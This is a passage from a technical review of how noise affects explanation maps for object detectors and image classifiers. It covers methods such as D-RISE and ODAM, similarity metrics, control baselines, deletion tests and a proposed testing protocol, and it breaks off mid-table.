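An attribution map for a detector explains one detection, which has a class, a box and sometimes a mask. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which adapts RISE to detectors. It works in four steps:

1. Draw a coarse grid of random ones and zeros, usually 16 by 16, then enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. The result is a mask M.
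2. Multiply the image by the mask, which blacks out the areas where the mask is zero, and run the detector again.
3. Compare every box in the new output with the detection to be explained. The similarity of the best match becomes the mask's weight w.
4. Repeat this with about 5,000 masks and add them up, each multiplied by its weight.

For a target detection t and a new box j, the formulas are

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) · cos(P_t, P_j) · O_j

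w_i = max_j s(t, j), and H = Σ_i w_i M_i

P is the list of class probabilities, and the cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions. O_j is the objectness score, the detector's probability that box j contains an object of any class. If a mask hides a dog's head and the best remaining box has an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.5 and an objectness of 0.6, the mask's weight is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A mask that leaves the head visible might have a weight of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.77. Over thousands of masks, the pixels of the head accumulate more weight than pixels that don't affect the detection.

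Some detectors don't supply all three factors. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) dropped the class term and multiplied IoU by the box's score, because the standard YOLOv8 software returns only the most likely class for each box. With this version, if noise changes a label from "van" to "car", the box keeps its full weight, and the map can't show why the label changed.

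ODAM instead uses gradients and the network's internal feature maps A_k. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, compute

H = max(0, Σ_k Φ(∂Y/∂A_k) ∘ A_k)

where Y is any one number in the detection, such as the "dog" score or the position of the left edge. The symbol ∘ means multiplication position by position, and Φ smooths the gradient with a filter that fits the size of the object. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole image, so its map for one person tends to highlight everyone in the picture. ODAM keeps the gradient at each position. Of the heat that fell inside labelled boxes on COCO, 35% of ODAM's landed on objects other than the target, compared with 77% for Grad-CAM and 71% for D-RISE.

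ODAM can produce separate maps for the class and for each edge of the box, which is useful if noise shifts a box without affecting its label. It is also much faster than D-RISE, with Zhao and Chan reporting about 2 milliseconds per detection, against about three minutes per image for D-RISE with 5,000 masks. D-RISE would take about 50 hours to test 100 images at ten noise levels with a single noise draw.

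A segmentation mask has thousands of pixels, so an explanation method needs to reduce it to one number. Seg-Grad-CAM does this by adding up the class scores over the region being explained and taking the gradient of the sum, as *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* describes (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024). Random masking can also be used for segmentation, with each random mask weighted by the Dice score between the new and the original object mask.

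The MiSuRe method first shows the network only the object's pixels. It widens the visible area step by step until the network reproduces its original mask with a Dice score above 0.9, then removes whatever the network doesn't need. Counting the widening steps on clean and noisy images would show whether noise makes a network depend more on an object's surroundings.

### Which detection to explain after noise

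Noise can delete a detection, move its box or change its class. The tester can then explain either the original detection or the detector's new output.

| Effect of the noise | Map for the original detection | Map for the current detection |
|---|---|---|
| box and class stay the same | evidence for the detection | the same evidence |
| box moves | evidence for the old position | evidence for the new position |
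| class changes | evidence for the old class | evidence for the new class |
| detection disappears | any evidence that remains | no map |

Explaining the original detection shows whether the noisy image still contains the evidence for it. Explaining the current detection shows what led to the output a user would see. Both tests are valid, but a paper that switches between them from image to image produces an average with no clear meaning.

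D-RISE can explain the original detection even after the detector has lost it, because any labelled box can be its target. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a backpack that a detector had missed. The saliency map highlighted the straps, so the detector still responded to them even though it reported no backpack.

They argue that gradient methods can't do the same because a missing detection gives the gradient no starting point. Many one-stage detectors allow a partial workaround. The detector still computes a score for the noisy image at the grid position that produced the box on the clean image, and the gradient can start from that score, however low it is. This works less well for RT-DETR, which selects a new set of queries for every image.

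If every mask has a weight near zero, the D-RISE map of a lost detection consists mostly of random variation, and rescaling it to full brightness makes it look like a real explanation. Saving the average weight with each map, or the raw score for ODAM, reveals such cases. The detector should also return its low-confidence boxes, because a strict threshold would set many weights to exactly zero.

### Lost detections and survivor bias

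Suppose a detector finds 100 objects in clean images. Under moderate noise it still finds 60 of them, and 45 of those keep a similar attribution map. The explanation is stable for 75% of the surviving detections but for only 45% of the original ones. Stronger noise can make the first figure look better:

| | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean detections | 100 | 100 |
| Still detected | 60 | 20 |
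| Still detected, with a similar map | 45 | 18 |
| Share of surviving detections | 75% | 90% |
| Share of all clean detections | 45% | 18% |

The 20 detections that survive strong noise are probably large, clear objects whose maps would have been stable anyway. A graph of the 75% and 90% would make explanations appear to improve as the noise gets stronger.

Testing only correct outputs is still reasonable when the aim is to separate changes in the explanation from changes in the prediction. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, studied how the explanation maps of three chest X-ray classifiers changed between two stages of training. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three classifiers got right at both stages, so their results don't describe the other 924, which include all the difficult ones.

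Reporting how many predictions survive the noise lets readers judge how serious survivor bias is. *AtomEx* (2026), which explains image classifiers, reports this number beside each stability score. At the stronger of its two noise levels, the classifier's decision stayed the same on all 43 beagle images and on 48 of 49 school bus images, so survivor bias could hardly have affected those scores. Detectors lose a far larger share of their predictions in heavy noise.

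### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Spearman's rank correlation orders the N pixels of each map from brightest to darkest and compares the ranks. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks. It ignores brightness scales, which suits maps from different images. But it gives every pixel the same importance, although most pixels in a typical map are dark background. Randomly reordering the brightest 5% of pixels among themselves lowers ρ only to 0.9999. Reordering the other 95% lowers it to 0.14, even if they are all nearly black and nobody could see the change.

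Top-pixel overlap avoids this by comparing only the brightest K% of each map, usually by IoU. It ignores the order of pixels within that set and everything outside it. It can be too strict, because a small bright spot that moves by its own width scores zero even if it is still on the same car. The result depends on K, so the tester should try several values. Some papers use a brightness threshold instead, as Elangovan and Ting do with 20% of the maximum, but the two sets can then differ greatly in size.

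The structural similarity measure (SSIM) is sensitive to changes in texture that a viewer would notice, but it can also be high when two maps share a meaningless pattern, such as a checkerboard from the network's architecture.

The share of attribution inside the object describes a single map, so the tester compares its values with and without noise:

share = (sum of the map inside the true box) / (sum of the whole map)

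The share of a map's total that falls inside the true box stays the same if the highlighted area moves from a person's head to their feet. The share also depends on the method's background level. D-RISE adds up masks with positive weights, so even irrelevant pixels end up well above zero. In Zhao and Chan's tests on COCO, the brightest pixel of a D-RISE map fell inside the true box for 83% of objects, but the box contained only 17% of the map's total, compared with 73% for ODAM.

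| Measure | Useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | overall order of the pixels | changes within a small bright area |
| Top-pixel overlap | whether the main evidence stays in place | order within the top set; near misses |
| SSIM | visible changes of texture | whether a shared pattern means anything |
| Share inside the object | heat leaking into the background | movement within the object |
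| Shift of the centre of mass | movement of the whole map | spreading or splitting around the same centre |

Averages over noise draws can hide rare but drastic changes. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define, looks for the largest one:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Φ(x) is the attribution map of image x, and r is the largest disturbance allowed. Yeh and colleagues estimate the max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map within that limit, by sampling disturbed images. Adding samples can raise the estimate but never lower it, so a comparison of two methods should use the same number of samples for each. It should also put their maps on the same scale, because dividing every map by ten divides the max-sensitivity by ten.

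The largest change found in random draws may be far below the true maximum, because the draws almost never include the most harmful disturbance. A paper describes the effect of noise better by reporting the average change and the largest change over a stated number of draws, such as 20. For a detector, the tester also has to decide how to count draws in which the detection disappears.

### Controls for a stability score

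Yeh and colleagues prove that "a vacuous constant explanation", such as the same grey rectangle for every image, gets the best possible max-sensitivity score. A stability score should therefore be compared with the scores of maps that are stable for uninteresting reasons, such as constant ones, and with the variation that the method produces without any noise.

D-RISE gives a different map each time it runs on the same clean image, because its masks are random. If two clean runs have a rank correlation of 0.80, a correlation of 0.78 between a clean and a noisy run is no evidence that noise changed anything. Using more masks reduces the variation between runs, but halving it takes four times as many masks.

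Fixing the random seed makes D-RISE repeatable, but it also makes the maps for the clean and the noisy image look more alike. The sum of a finite set of masks is slightly uneven, and the same seed produces the same unevenness in both maps. Using a different seed for each image avoids this. The other settings should stay fixed, since *BSED* (2023) shows that D-RISE maps vary with the method's parameters, and Zhao and Chan found that a 16 by 16 grid suited a baseball bat better than a person.

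Two maps can also be similar only because both lie on the same object. If a box covers 10% of the image and two maps each place their top 5% of pixels at random inside it, their expected IoU is 0.33, compared with 0.03 if those pixels could fall anywhere in the image. A smooth blob at the centre of the detected box can serve as a control. If the blob resembles the clean map as closely as the noisy map does, the similarity score is evidence only that the box stayed in place.

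The two controls can serve as the ends of a scale:

adjusted similarity = (S − S_blob) / (S_repeat − S_blob)

The score is (S − S_blob) / (S_repeat − S_blob), where S is the similarity between the clean and the noisy map, S_blob the similarity between the clean map and the blob, and S_repeat the similarity between two clean runs. If these are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, the score is 0.5. A gradient method such as ODAM gives practically the same map every time, so its S_repeat is 1. If S_repeat is barely above S_blob, the range between them is too small for the score to be useful, and the method needs more masks.

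Testing with a single attribution method can't establish that a detector's explanations are stable. Elangovan and Ting compared attribution maps from before and after the final stage of training. With LayerCAM, the maps overlapped more for the classifier InceptionV3 than for DenseNet201 (0.78 against 0.70), but with Grad-CAM++ they overlapped less (0.64 against 0.69). They studied training rather than noise, but the results of a noise test could also depend on the attribution method, so it should use at least two methods that work differently.

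### Why a stable map can be wrong

Suppose a detector recognizes a car in a clean image mainly by the fine pattern of its grille. When noise hides that pattern, the detector finds the car by its outline instead. A faithful explanation map should then move from the grille to the outline. A map that stayed on the grille would get a perfect stability score, but it would not show what the detector used in the noisy image.

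Stability is therefore easy to interpret only when the tester also knows whether each map is faithful:

| | Map is faithful on the noisy image | Map is not faithful on the noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| Map stays similar | the detector relies on the same evidence | the map hides a change |
| Map changes | the detector relies on different evidence | noise has broken the explanation |

Even a faithful gradient map can switch between two parts of an object that support the detection almost equally, so a changed map doesn't always mean a large change in the detector.

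An explanation map that looks convincing still needs to be tested for faithfulness. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how reasonable a map looks to a person. They found that classifiers trained to resist noise often had more plausible maps but not consistently more faithful ones.

Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict, however. Yeh and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by changing the input by an amount I and checking how well the map predicts the change in the output f:

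infidelity = average of (I · Φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

They found that moderate smoothing of a map, as in SmoothGrad, could lower both its sensitivity and its infidelity. Smoothing without limit would turn it into the constant map.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes the image's pixels one step at a time, starting with those that are brightest in the explanation map, and records the detector's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score falls quickly, so a small area under the score curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

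For a detector, the score has to belong to the right object. Andres and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of two people beside a robot arm. After they removed the most important pixels of one person, the highest "person" score stayed high because the detector still found the other. Their measure, D-Deletion, counts only boxes that match the target in class and position:

D-Deletion = area under the curve of max_j (O_j · [C_j = C_t] · [IoU(t, j) > γ])

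Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. C is the class, O_j the score of box j and γ the smallest overlap allowed. With a fixed γ, a tiny shift of the box can make the score drop to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid this by using the D-RISE similarity, which falls gradually, as the score. *EIVE* (2026) records class confidence and box IoU separately, so it also shows which of the two depends on the removed pixels.

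Deletion and insertion are imperfect even on clean images. Removing pixels leaves patches unlike anything in the training data, and Nielsen and colleagues report that the two tests can give contradictory rankings of methods. *EIVE* suggests that deletion may favour maps that spread over a wide area, because removing a wide area takes away more evidence at once. Results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates with two kinds of replacement.

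Noise can also distort the comparison by changing the starting score. Suppose a detection has a confidence of 0.90 on the clean image and 0.40 on the noisy one, and the two deletion curves have the same shape, each averaging half its starting score. The areas under the curves are 0.45 and 0.20. Because a smaller area is read as greater faithfulness, the noisy map looks more than twice as faithful. Dividing by the starting score corrects this example but fails for weak detections. If the score starts at 0.05, a chance rise to 0.10 counts as 200% of the starting score.

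*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) handles the same problem by sorting detections into bins by starting score and comparing two sets of images only within each bin. This only partly solves the problem for noise, because a clean detection with a score of 0.40 is usually of a difficult object, while a noisy one with the same score may be of an easy object that noise has obscured.

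A cleaner comparison applies several maps to the *same* image, so that the starting score is identical. The tester removes pixels from the noisy image in the order of the noisy map, then in the order of the clean map, and does the same with the clean image. Suppose the areas under the deletion curve are as follows:

| Order of removal | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| clean map | 0.30 | 0.22 |
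| noisy map | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| blob on the box | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| random | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Only values in the same column are comparable. Each map scores best on its own image, so the change in the map reflects a real change in what the detector relies on. If the noisy map had scored 0.24 on the noisy image, it would have been no better than a blob. If the clean map had scored lowest on both images, the detector would probably still rely on the same pixels, and noise would have damaged only the map.

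The choice of replacement pixels also matters, because a flat grey patch stands out in a noisy image by having no noise. Blurring the noisy image is worse, because it reduces the noise. Averaging over 5 by 5 pixels cuts σ to a fifth, so an insertion test that starts from the blurred image may begin with the object already visible. Filling the gaps with a blurred copy of the *clean* image plus fresh noise of the same σ keeps the noise level even across the picture.

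### Randomizing the weights

An attribution map should depend on what the network has learned. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested this by replacing a detector's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layers, until none of the training remained. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining the trained detector. Such a map might still do very well in a noise test, for example if the method only traces edges in the image.

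Researchers tested Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0 with two gradient methods, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. They then examined 15 detections by eye and scored how strongly the maps responded to randomization. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation, whose maps showed a checkerboard pattern even after randomization. SSIM stayed high for these maps because the pattern stayed the same, although its centre moved across the image.

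The paper is inconsistent about what counts as passing. According to its text, all the methods pass because the maps change, but its figure captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing. The scores are also rough because they come from only 15 detections. The outcome depended on the detector as well as the method, so anyone testing explanations under noise should repeat the check for every combination of the two. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the check on D-RISE and got unintelligible maps, which is the correct result.

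Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on detection errors with a known cause. They put a coloured dot at a corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box and trained YOLOv3 on these images. Moving the dot could then make the detector report a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot. Adding noise to such images would show whether an explanation method can still find the known cause.

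### Available software

A tutorial for NRTK combines it with XAITK-Saliency, a library of attribution methods, to run a robustness test and D-RISE in the same program. The program tests a YOLO11 model on 27 aerial images from VisDrone, applying blur and salt noise (which turns random pixels white) at five levels each. At each level, it computes mAP, then makes D-RISE maps for up to ten detections per image. A user could replace the salt noise with Gaussian noise and keep the rest of the program.

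The tutorial is a useful starting point for a stability test, but it is incomplete. It compares each map with an object's true box and never compares the noisy map with the clean one. It uses 150 masks, so the random variation is nearly six times what it would be with 5,000 masks and the same settings. It also uses the same seed at every noise level. Finally, it assigns each detection to the true box with the highest IoU without requiring a minimum overlap, so a false detection in the background is still matched to an object.

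The tutorial's output shows survivor bias. The plotting function skips every noise level at which it can't find the tracked box. In the published run with salt noise, the tutorial leaves out the strongest level and the function skips three of the remaining four, so only the noise-free image is left. Yet the tutorial's text interprets four maps and concludes that noise shifted the model's focus to other areas.

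### A protocol

These steps extend the noise sweep to explanations:

1. Choose the clean detections to explain before making any map, with a fixed number from each class and object size. Include only correct detections, and record how many there are.
2. Decide whether the maps explain the original detection or the current one. If there is time for both, report them separately.
3. Choose two attribution methods that work differently, such as D-RISE and ODAM. Randomize the detector's weights and drop any method whose maps barely change.
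4. Run each method twice on the clean images, with different seeds, and make a blob for every detected box.
5. Add noise at several levels, with at least five draws per image. Match detections one to one by class and an IoU of at least 0.50, and count those that survive, move, change class or disappear.
6. Compare the clean and noisy maps by top-pixel overlap and one measure of the whole map. Report the scores next to those of the repeated runs and the blobs.
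7. Run the deletion test on the noisy images with the noisy map, the clean map, the blob and a random order.
8. At every σ, give the share of stable maps among the surviving detections and among all the original ones. Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole photographs, as in the accuracy sweep.

The threshold for counting two maps as similar should come from the controls on a separate set of images. A fixed threshold such as 0.70 could be impossible for D-RISE to reach with few masks, but trivial for a method that draws a smooth blob on every object.

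## What experiments on noisy explanations have found

There is little evidence on how Gaussian noise affects explanations of object detectors. Theodoridis and colleagues published one picture of attribution maps in Gaussian noise. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, scored a detector's explanations on COCO images, but altered those images in several ways at once. Neither study shows how much a detector's maps change as σ rises. Experiments on image classifiers have measured such changes, but classifiers don't predict boxes, which can move or disappear.

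### Object detectors and segmentation networks

The picture by Theodoridis and colleagues shows ODAM maps for Mask R-CNN on one COCO image, with Gaussian noise at level 3. They chose it from cases where the network found an object in the clean image but missed it in the noisy one. This was a sensible way to find examples worth looking at, which was their purpose, but one image can't show how often maps change, or what happens to the maps of detections that survive the noise, since it was chosen because the detection failed. The maps also cover activations inside the regions that Mask R-CNN proposes, so they don't explain the outline of the mask it draws.

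Gupta and colleagues measured faithfulness rather than stability, using the open-vocabulary detector GroundingDINO. An existing method, Visual Precision Search, divides the image into small patches and ranks them by how much they help the detector find the object. SEEDS and SLICO are two ways of making such patches. A good ranking gives a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The altered images had random blurs, rotations and other changes.

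| Method | Patches | Insertion, clean | Insertion, altered | Deletion, clean | Deletion, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Precision Search | SEEDS | 0.288 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| Visual Precision Search | SLICO | 0.351 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.030 |
| Gupta and colleagues | SEEDS | 0.306 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.036 |
| Gupta and colleagues | SLICO | 0.373 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.026 |

On the altered images, the explanations from Visual Precision Search lost more than three quarters of their insertion score, a sign that they had become far worse. But their deletion score, for which lower is better, improved by falling about half. The two results probably conflict because GroundingDINO was less confident on the altered images, which lowers both scores however good the ranking is. The table doesn't give the starting confidences, so the drop in insertion can't count as evidence that the explanations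 themselves broke down.

Comparing two methods on the same altered images avoids this problem. On these images, the method of Gupta and colleagues has twice the insertion score of Visual Precision Search, but its deletion score is better with only one of the two kinds of patch. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the network's weights several times, measures how unusual the resulting gradients are compared with those on training images, and favours patches whose gradients look normal. The experiment therefore doesn't test that method against pixel noise alone.

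### Heatmaps of image classifiers

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming result for gradient methods. Its detector classifies a whole image as real or AI-generated and draws no boxes. The researchers computed an attribution map, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03 to the input, recomputed the map and measured the rank correlation ρ between the two maps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this σ is about 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. They used two noise draws per image and kept the larger value of 1 − ρ.

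The averages were between 0.91 and 1.09 for integrated gradients and two versions of Grad-CAM. These correspond to correlations between 0.09 and −0.09, so the order of the pixels in the noisy map was almost unrelated to their order in the clean one. The sample size is unclear because Kuturin and colleagues describe a run on 184 images, but their list of settings gives 10 for this test.

Attention rollout did much better, though on a different test. It multiplies the attention matrices of a transformer's layers to estimate how information from each image patch flows through the network. On 10 images, the maps made before and after JPEG compression had a rank correlation above 0.99. Kuturin and colleagues report no such figure for noise. Rollout also leaves out the small trained network that classifies the image as "real" or "generated", so its map would be the same for either result.

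Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, found much more stable heatmaps, at least for some images. They converted the bytes of malicious programs into images in eight ways and trained a MobileNetV2 on each kind to recognize 17 malware families. Then they added noise with σ = 5 on the 0 to 255 scale and compared the Grad-CAM maps, using 50 images of each kind and five noise draws per image. They measured faithfulness, the insertion score minus the deletion score, on 200 images of each kind without added noise.

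| Kind of picture | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 20% of pixels | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byteclass | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.118 | 54% |
| Grayscale | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.056 | 59% |
| Byteclass Hilbert | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.053 | 43% |
| HIT | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.095 | 53% |
| Bigram Cartesian | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.106 | 60% |
| Entropy Hilbert | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.121 | 69% |
| Bigram Polar | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.229 | 61% |
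| Spiral | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.081 | 49% |

The correlation ranges from 0.55 to 0.94 even though every row uses the same attribution method, network design and σ, so Grad-CAM has no single stability score at σ = 5. The way the pictures represent bytes may explain the range. Byteclass pictures use a few distinct colours for different kinds of byte, so weak noise is small compared with the differences that carry information. Bigram Polar pictures plot how often pairs of bytes occur, and some of those differences may be faint enough for noise at σ = 5 to disturb.

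Training also affects stability. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2020 that gradient maps under noise were far more similar for classifiers trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training). This is plausible in theory, since the gradients of a smoother score change less. But Nielsen and colleagues found that training for robustness doesn't reliably make maps more faithful.

### Noise added to gradients

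*CF-CAM* (He, Pan and Yao, 2025) compared four heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 that recognizes tuberculosis in chest X-rays, adding noise to the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. The images stayed clean, although the paper's discussion refers to "input perturbations". The published curves show structural similarity for σ from 1 to 10, but this σ is in units of the gradient and has no fixed relation to brightness, so the curves don't show how the heatmaps respond to image noise.

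In these curves, ordinary Grad-CAM had a similarity of only about 0.2 over the whole range. Grad-CAM++ and its smoothed version fell from about 0.8 to 0.65, and the new method, CF-CAM, stayed highest. Grad-CAM's flat curve suggests that even the weakest noise overwhelmed the gradients, so stronger noise could do no further damage.

CF-CAM's advantage may come partly from how it uses the gradients. It passes the channel weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive. If the original gradients are much smaller than 1, the weights are nearly equal, and the heatmap is close to a plain average of the activation maps. The test added no noise to those maps, so such a heatmap would be stable even if it showed little about why the network produced its output. Noise in the image would change the activations as well as the gradients, but He, Pan and Yao did not test image noise.

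### Rankings of concepts

A third kind of explanation is a list of concepts instead of a heatmap. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on concepts such as the parts and colours of a bird, then computes the class from those scores alone. The highest-scoring concepts are the explanation. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on clean and corrupted copies of the same images. All three use CLIP, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding.

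These results are for one of them, Post-hoc CBM, on ImageNet with Gaussian noise. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the clean and noisy embeddings and equals 1 when the directions are identical.

| Noise level | PSNR | Accuracy | Images with a new top concept | Rank correlation of concepts | Cosine similarity of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | – | 72% | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24.5 dB | 59% | 58% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
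| 2 | 21.4 dB | 50% | 66% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 18.4 dB | 36% | 78% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 15.8 dB | 21% | 89% | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 13.4 dB | 8% | 96% | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise largely preserves the direction of the embedding and that most of the damage appears in the concepts. The similarity of 0.59 is weaker evidence of a preserved direction than it appears, because CLIP gives even unrelated photographs fairly similar embeddings. Comparing it with the similarity between different images would show how much of the original information is left.

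Part of the reordering depends on how the model computes its concept scores. Another of the three models, DCBM, spreads a total of 1 over 2,048 concepts, so their scores are nearly equal. Each score varies by only a few hundred-thousandths between clean images, and the model then divides by that variation, which magnifies small shifts. At noise level 1, its top concept changed in 73% of images, compared with 58% for Post-hoc CBM. The overall size of the DCBM scores changed by less than 0.1% over the ten kinds of corruption, even at level 5, so a monitor that checked only that size would detect almost nothing.

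### Why some explanations look more stable

The four sets of rank correlations use different networks and disturbances, so they do not give a ranking of methods:

| Explanation | Network | Disturbance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | malware classifiers | noise, σ = 5 | 0.55 to 0.94 |
| integrated gradients and two versions of Grad-CAM | classifier of AI-generated images | noise, σ of about 8 | −0.09 to 0.09 |
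| attention rollout | classifier of AI-generated images | JPEG compression | above 0.99 |
| concept ranking | Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | noise, levels 1 to 5 | 0.78 to 0.21 |

Coarse heatmaps have two advantages over pixel gradients. First, each value describes a large part of the image, so much of the pixel noise averages out before it reaches the layer where the method computes the map. Second, the map does not show small movements of the evidence. MobileNetV2's last layer has 7 by 7 positions, which the software enlarges to 224 by 224 pixels. Each position then covers a square 32 pixels wide, so evidence that moves by ten pixels will often stay within the same square. The certification results of Anani and colleagues for last-layer maps agree with this.

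Averaging the gradients, the step that distinguishes Grad-CAM, has no effect in the malware classifiers. Bhavikatti and Stamp also computed HiResCAM maps, which keep a separate gradient at every position, and found an average difference of only 4 × 10⁻⁸ from Grad-CAM. They attribute this to the small size of the last layer, but the exact reason is that the network next averages each channel over all 49 positions, which gives every position in a channel the same gradient. Averaging these equal gradients changes nothing, so the remaining difference is rounding error.

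In the test of AI-generated images, the coarse Grad-CAM maps, with only 24 by 24 values, were just as unstable as the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients. This classifier relies on faint traces of generation spread over the whole picture, which even weak noise can disturb. The Grad-CAM maps were also poor without noise. When Kuturin and colleagues removed the highlighted regions, the score fell no further than when they removed random ones. There is no reason to expect a map with so little connection to the network's output to remain stable when the input changes.

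### Which changes first

In the concept models, the explanation usually changes before the prediction. At noise level 1, Post-hoc CBM still classified 59% of ImageNet images correctly, but only 42% of images kept their top concept. Even if the model got every one of those 42% right, another 17% of all images must have had a correct label and a new top concept. That is 29% of the correct predictions, and the true share may be much higher. The same calculation gives these minimum shares for other combinations at level 1:

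| Model and images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, level 1 | New top concept | Correct predictions with a new top concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | 72% | 59% | 58% | at least 29% |
| DCBM, ImageNet | 70% | 54% | 73% | at least 50% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds (CUB) | 78% | 64% | 69% | at least 52% |
| DCBM, birds (CUB) | 76% | 57% | 87% | at least 77% |
| Post-hoc CBM, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 84% | 80% | at least 76% |

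The CIFAR-10 noise is weaker, with a PSNR of 28 dB, or a σ of about 10. It changed the top concept in four out of five images, while accuracy fell by only 11 points. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the correct class often scores well above the others, and many mixtures of concepts can produce the same prediction.

Some of this gap is unavoidable. A ranking of thousands of concepts can change whenever two close scores swap places, but a label changes only when another class overtakes it. Similarly, almost any noise alters a heatmap slightly, but a detection is lost only when its score falls below the threshold. To claim that maps fail first, a tester needs to define failure for both maps and detections. For example, a map could count as failed when it resembles the clean map no more than a blob on the same box does.

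Predictions can also change while the explanation stays the same. Kuturin and colleagues saved 3,000 photographs in eight versions, with different compression and resizing. Their final classifier's prediction changed in at least one version for a third of the photographs. Explanations from attention rollout, tested on other images, barely changed under compression. An explanation method that doesn't depend on the final score can't reliably show when that score has crossed a threshold.

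For detectors, it is still unclear whether the explanation or the detection fails first as noise increases. The GroundingDINO results combine the explanation score and the detector's confidence in a single number. In the Mask R-CNN image, the model no longer detected the object, so it doesn't show whether the map would have changed at a lower σ, when the model could still detect the object.

### Whether a changed explanation predicts an error

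In tests of Post-hoc CBM on ImageNet, the share of explanations that changed over the whole test set was a fair guide to the loss of accuracy, whichever corruption caused it. Four very different corruptions lowered accuracy to about 60%: Gaussian noise, fog and missing pixels at level 1, and a large covered patch at level 4. Each changed the top concept for 57% to 63% of the images.

Despite that relationship, a changed explanation is not a reliable sign that the model has misclassified a particular image. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two corrupted copies of a cockatoo photograph. In one, missing pixels reordered the concepts and the model changed its answer to "American egret". In the other, motion blur reordered them just as visibly, but the answer stayed correct. These are only two images, but the minimum shares above show that explanations commonly change while the answer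 stays correct.

Zhang and colleagues describe a change in the order of the concepts as necessary but not sufficient for a wrong prediction. Strictly, only the concept scores have to change, not their order. The final layer adds up weighted scores, so another class's total can exceed the correct class's total while the concepts stay in the same order.

A direct test would record, for every image or detection, how much the explanation changed and whether the output became wrong. It could then pair failed cases with cases that stayed correct and compute how often the explanation changed more in the failed one. The change in the explanation would also have to predict errors better than a simpler signal, the drop in the model's confidence. Such a test needs the clean version of each image, which isn't available from a camera in use.

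The unstable concepts seem to cause some of the errors. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed under ten kinds of corruption, removed the concepts that changed most and retrained the final layer on clean images. Accuracy on moderately corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the bird images. Removing random concepts never helped. In DCBM, where each concept is a crop from a training photograph, the least stable crops were small, thin and low-resolution, while the most stable showed whole objects. This fits the idea that corruption destroys fine detail first, although Gaussian noise was only one of the ten corruptions.

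### Stability and faithfulness

In Bhavikatti and Stamp's results, the rank correlation between stability and faithfulness across all eight kinds of picture is −0.33, or −0.18 without Bigram Polar. With so few kinds, neither value can be distinguished from no relationship. Bhavikatti and Stamp described their stability rankings as "nearly the inverse" of their faithfulness rankings and saw a fundamental tension between the two. Bigram Polar pictures fit this description, with the most faithful maps and the second least stable, but Byteclass maps were the most stable and the third most faithful.

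The comparison is also between eight separately trained networks. A network that is more confident in the correct family can get a higher faithfulness score for reasons unrelated to its heatmap. The results therefore don't show that making one network's maps more stable would make them less faithful.

In the experiments of Kuturin and colleagues, some stable maps were useful and others useless, and the same was true of unstable maps. In the deletion column, "better" means that removing the highlighted regions changed the score more than removing random regions did.

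| Map | Stability | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
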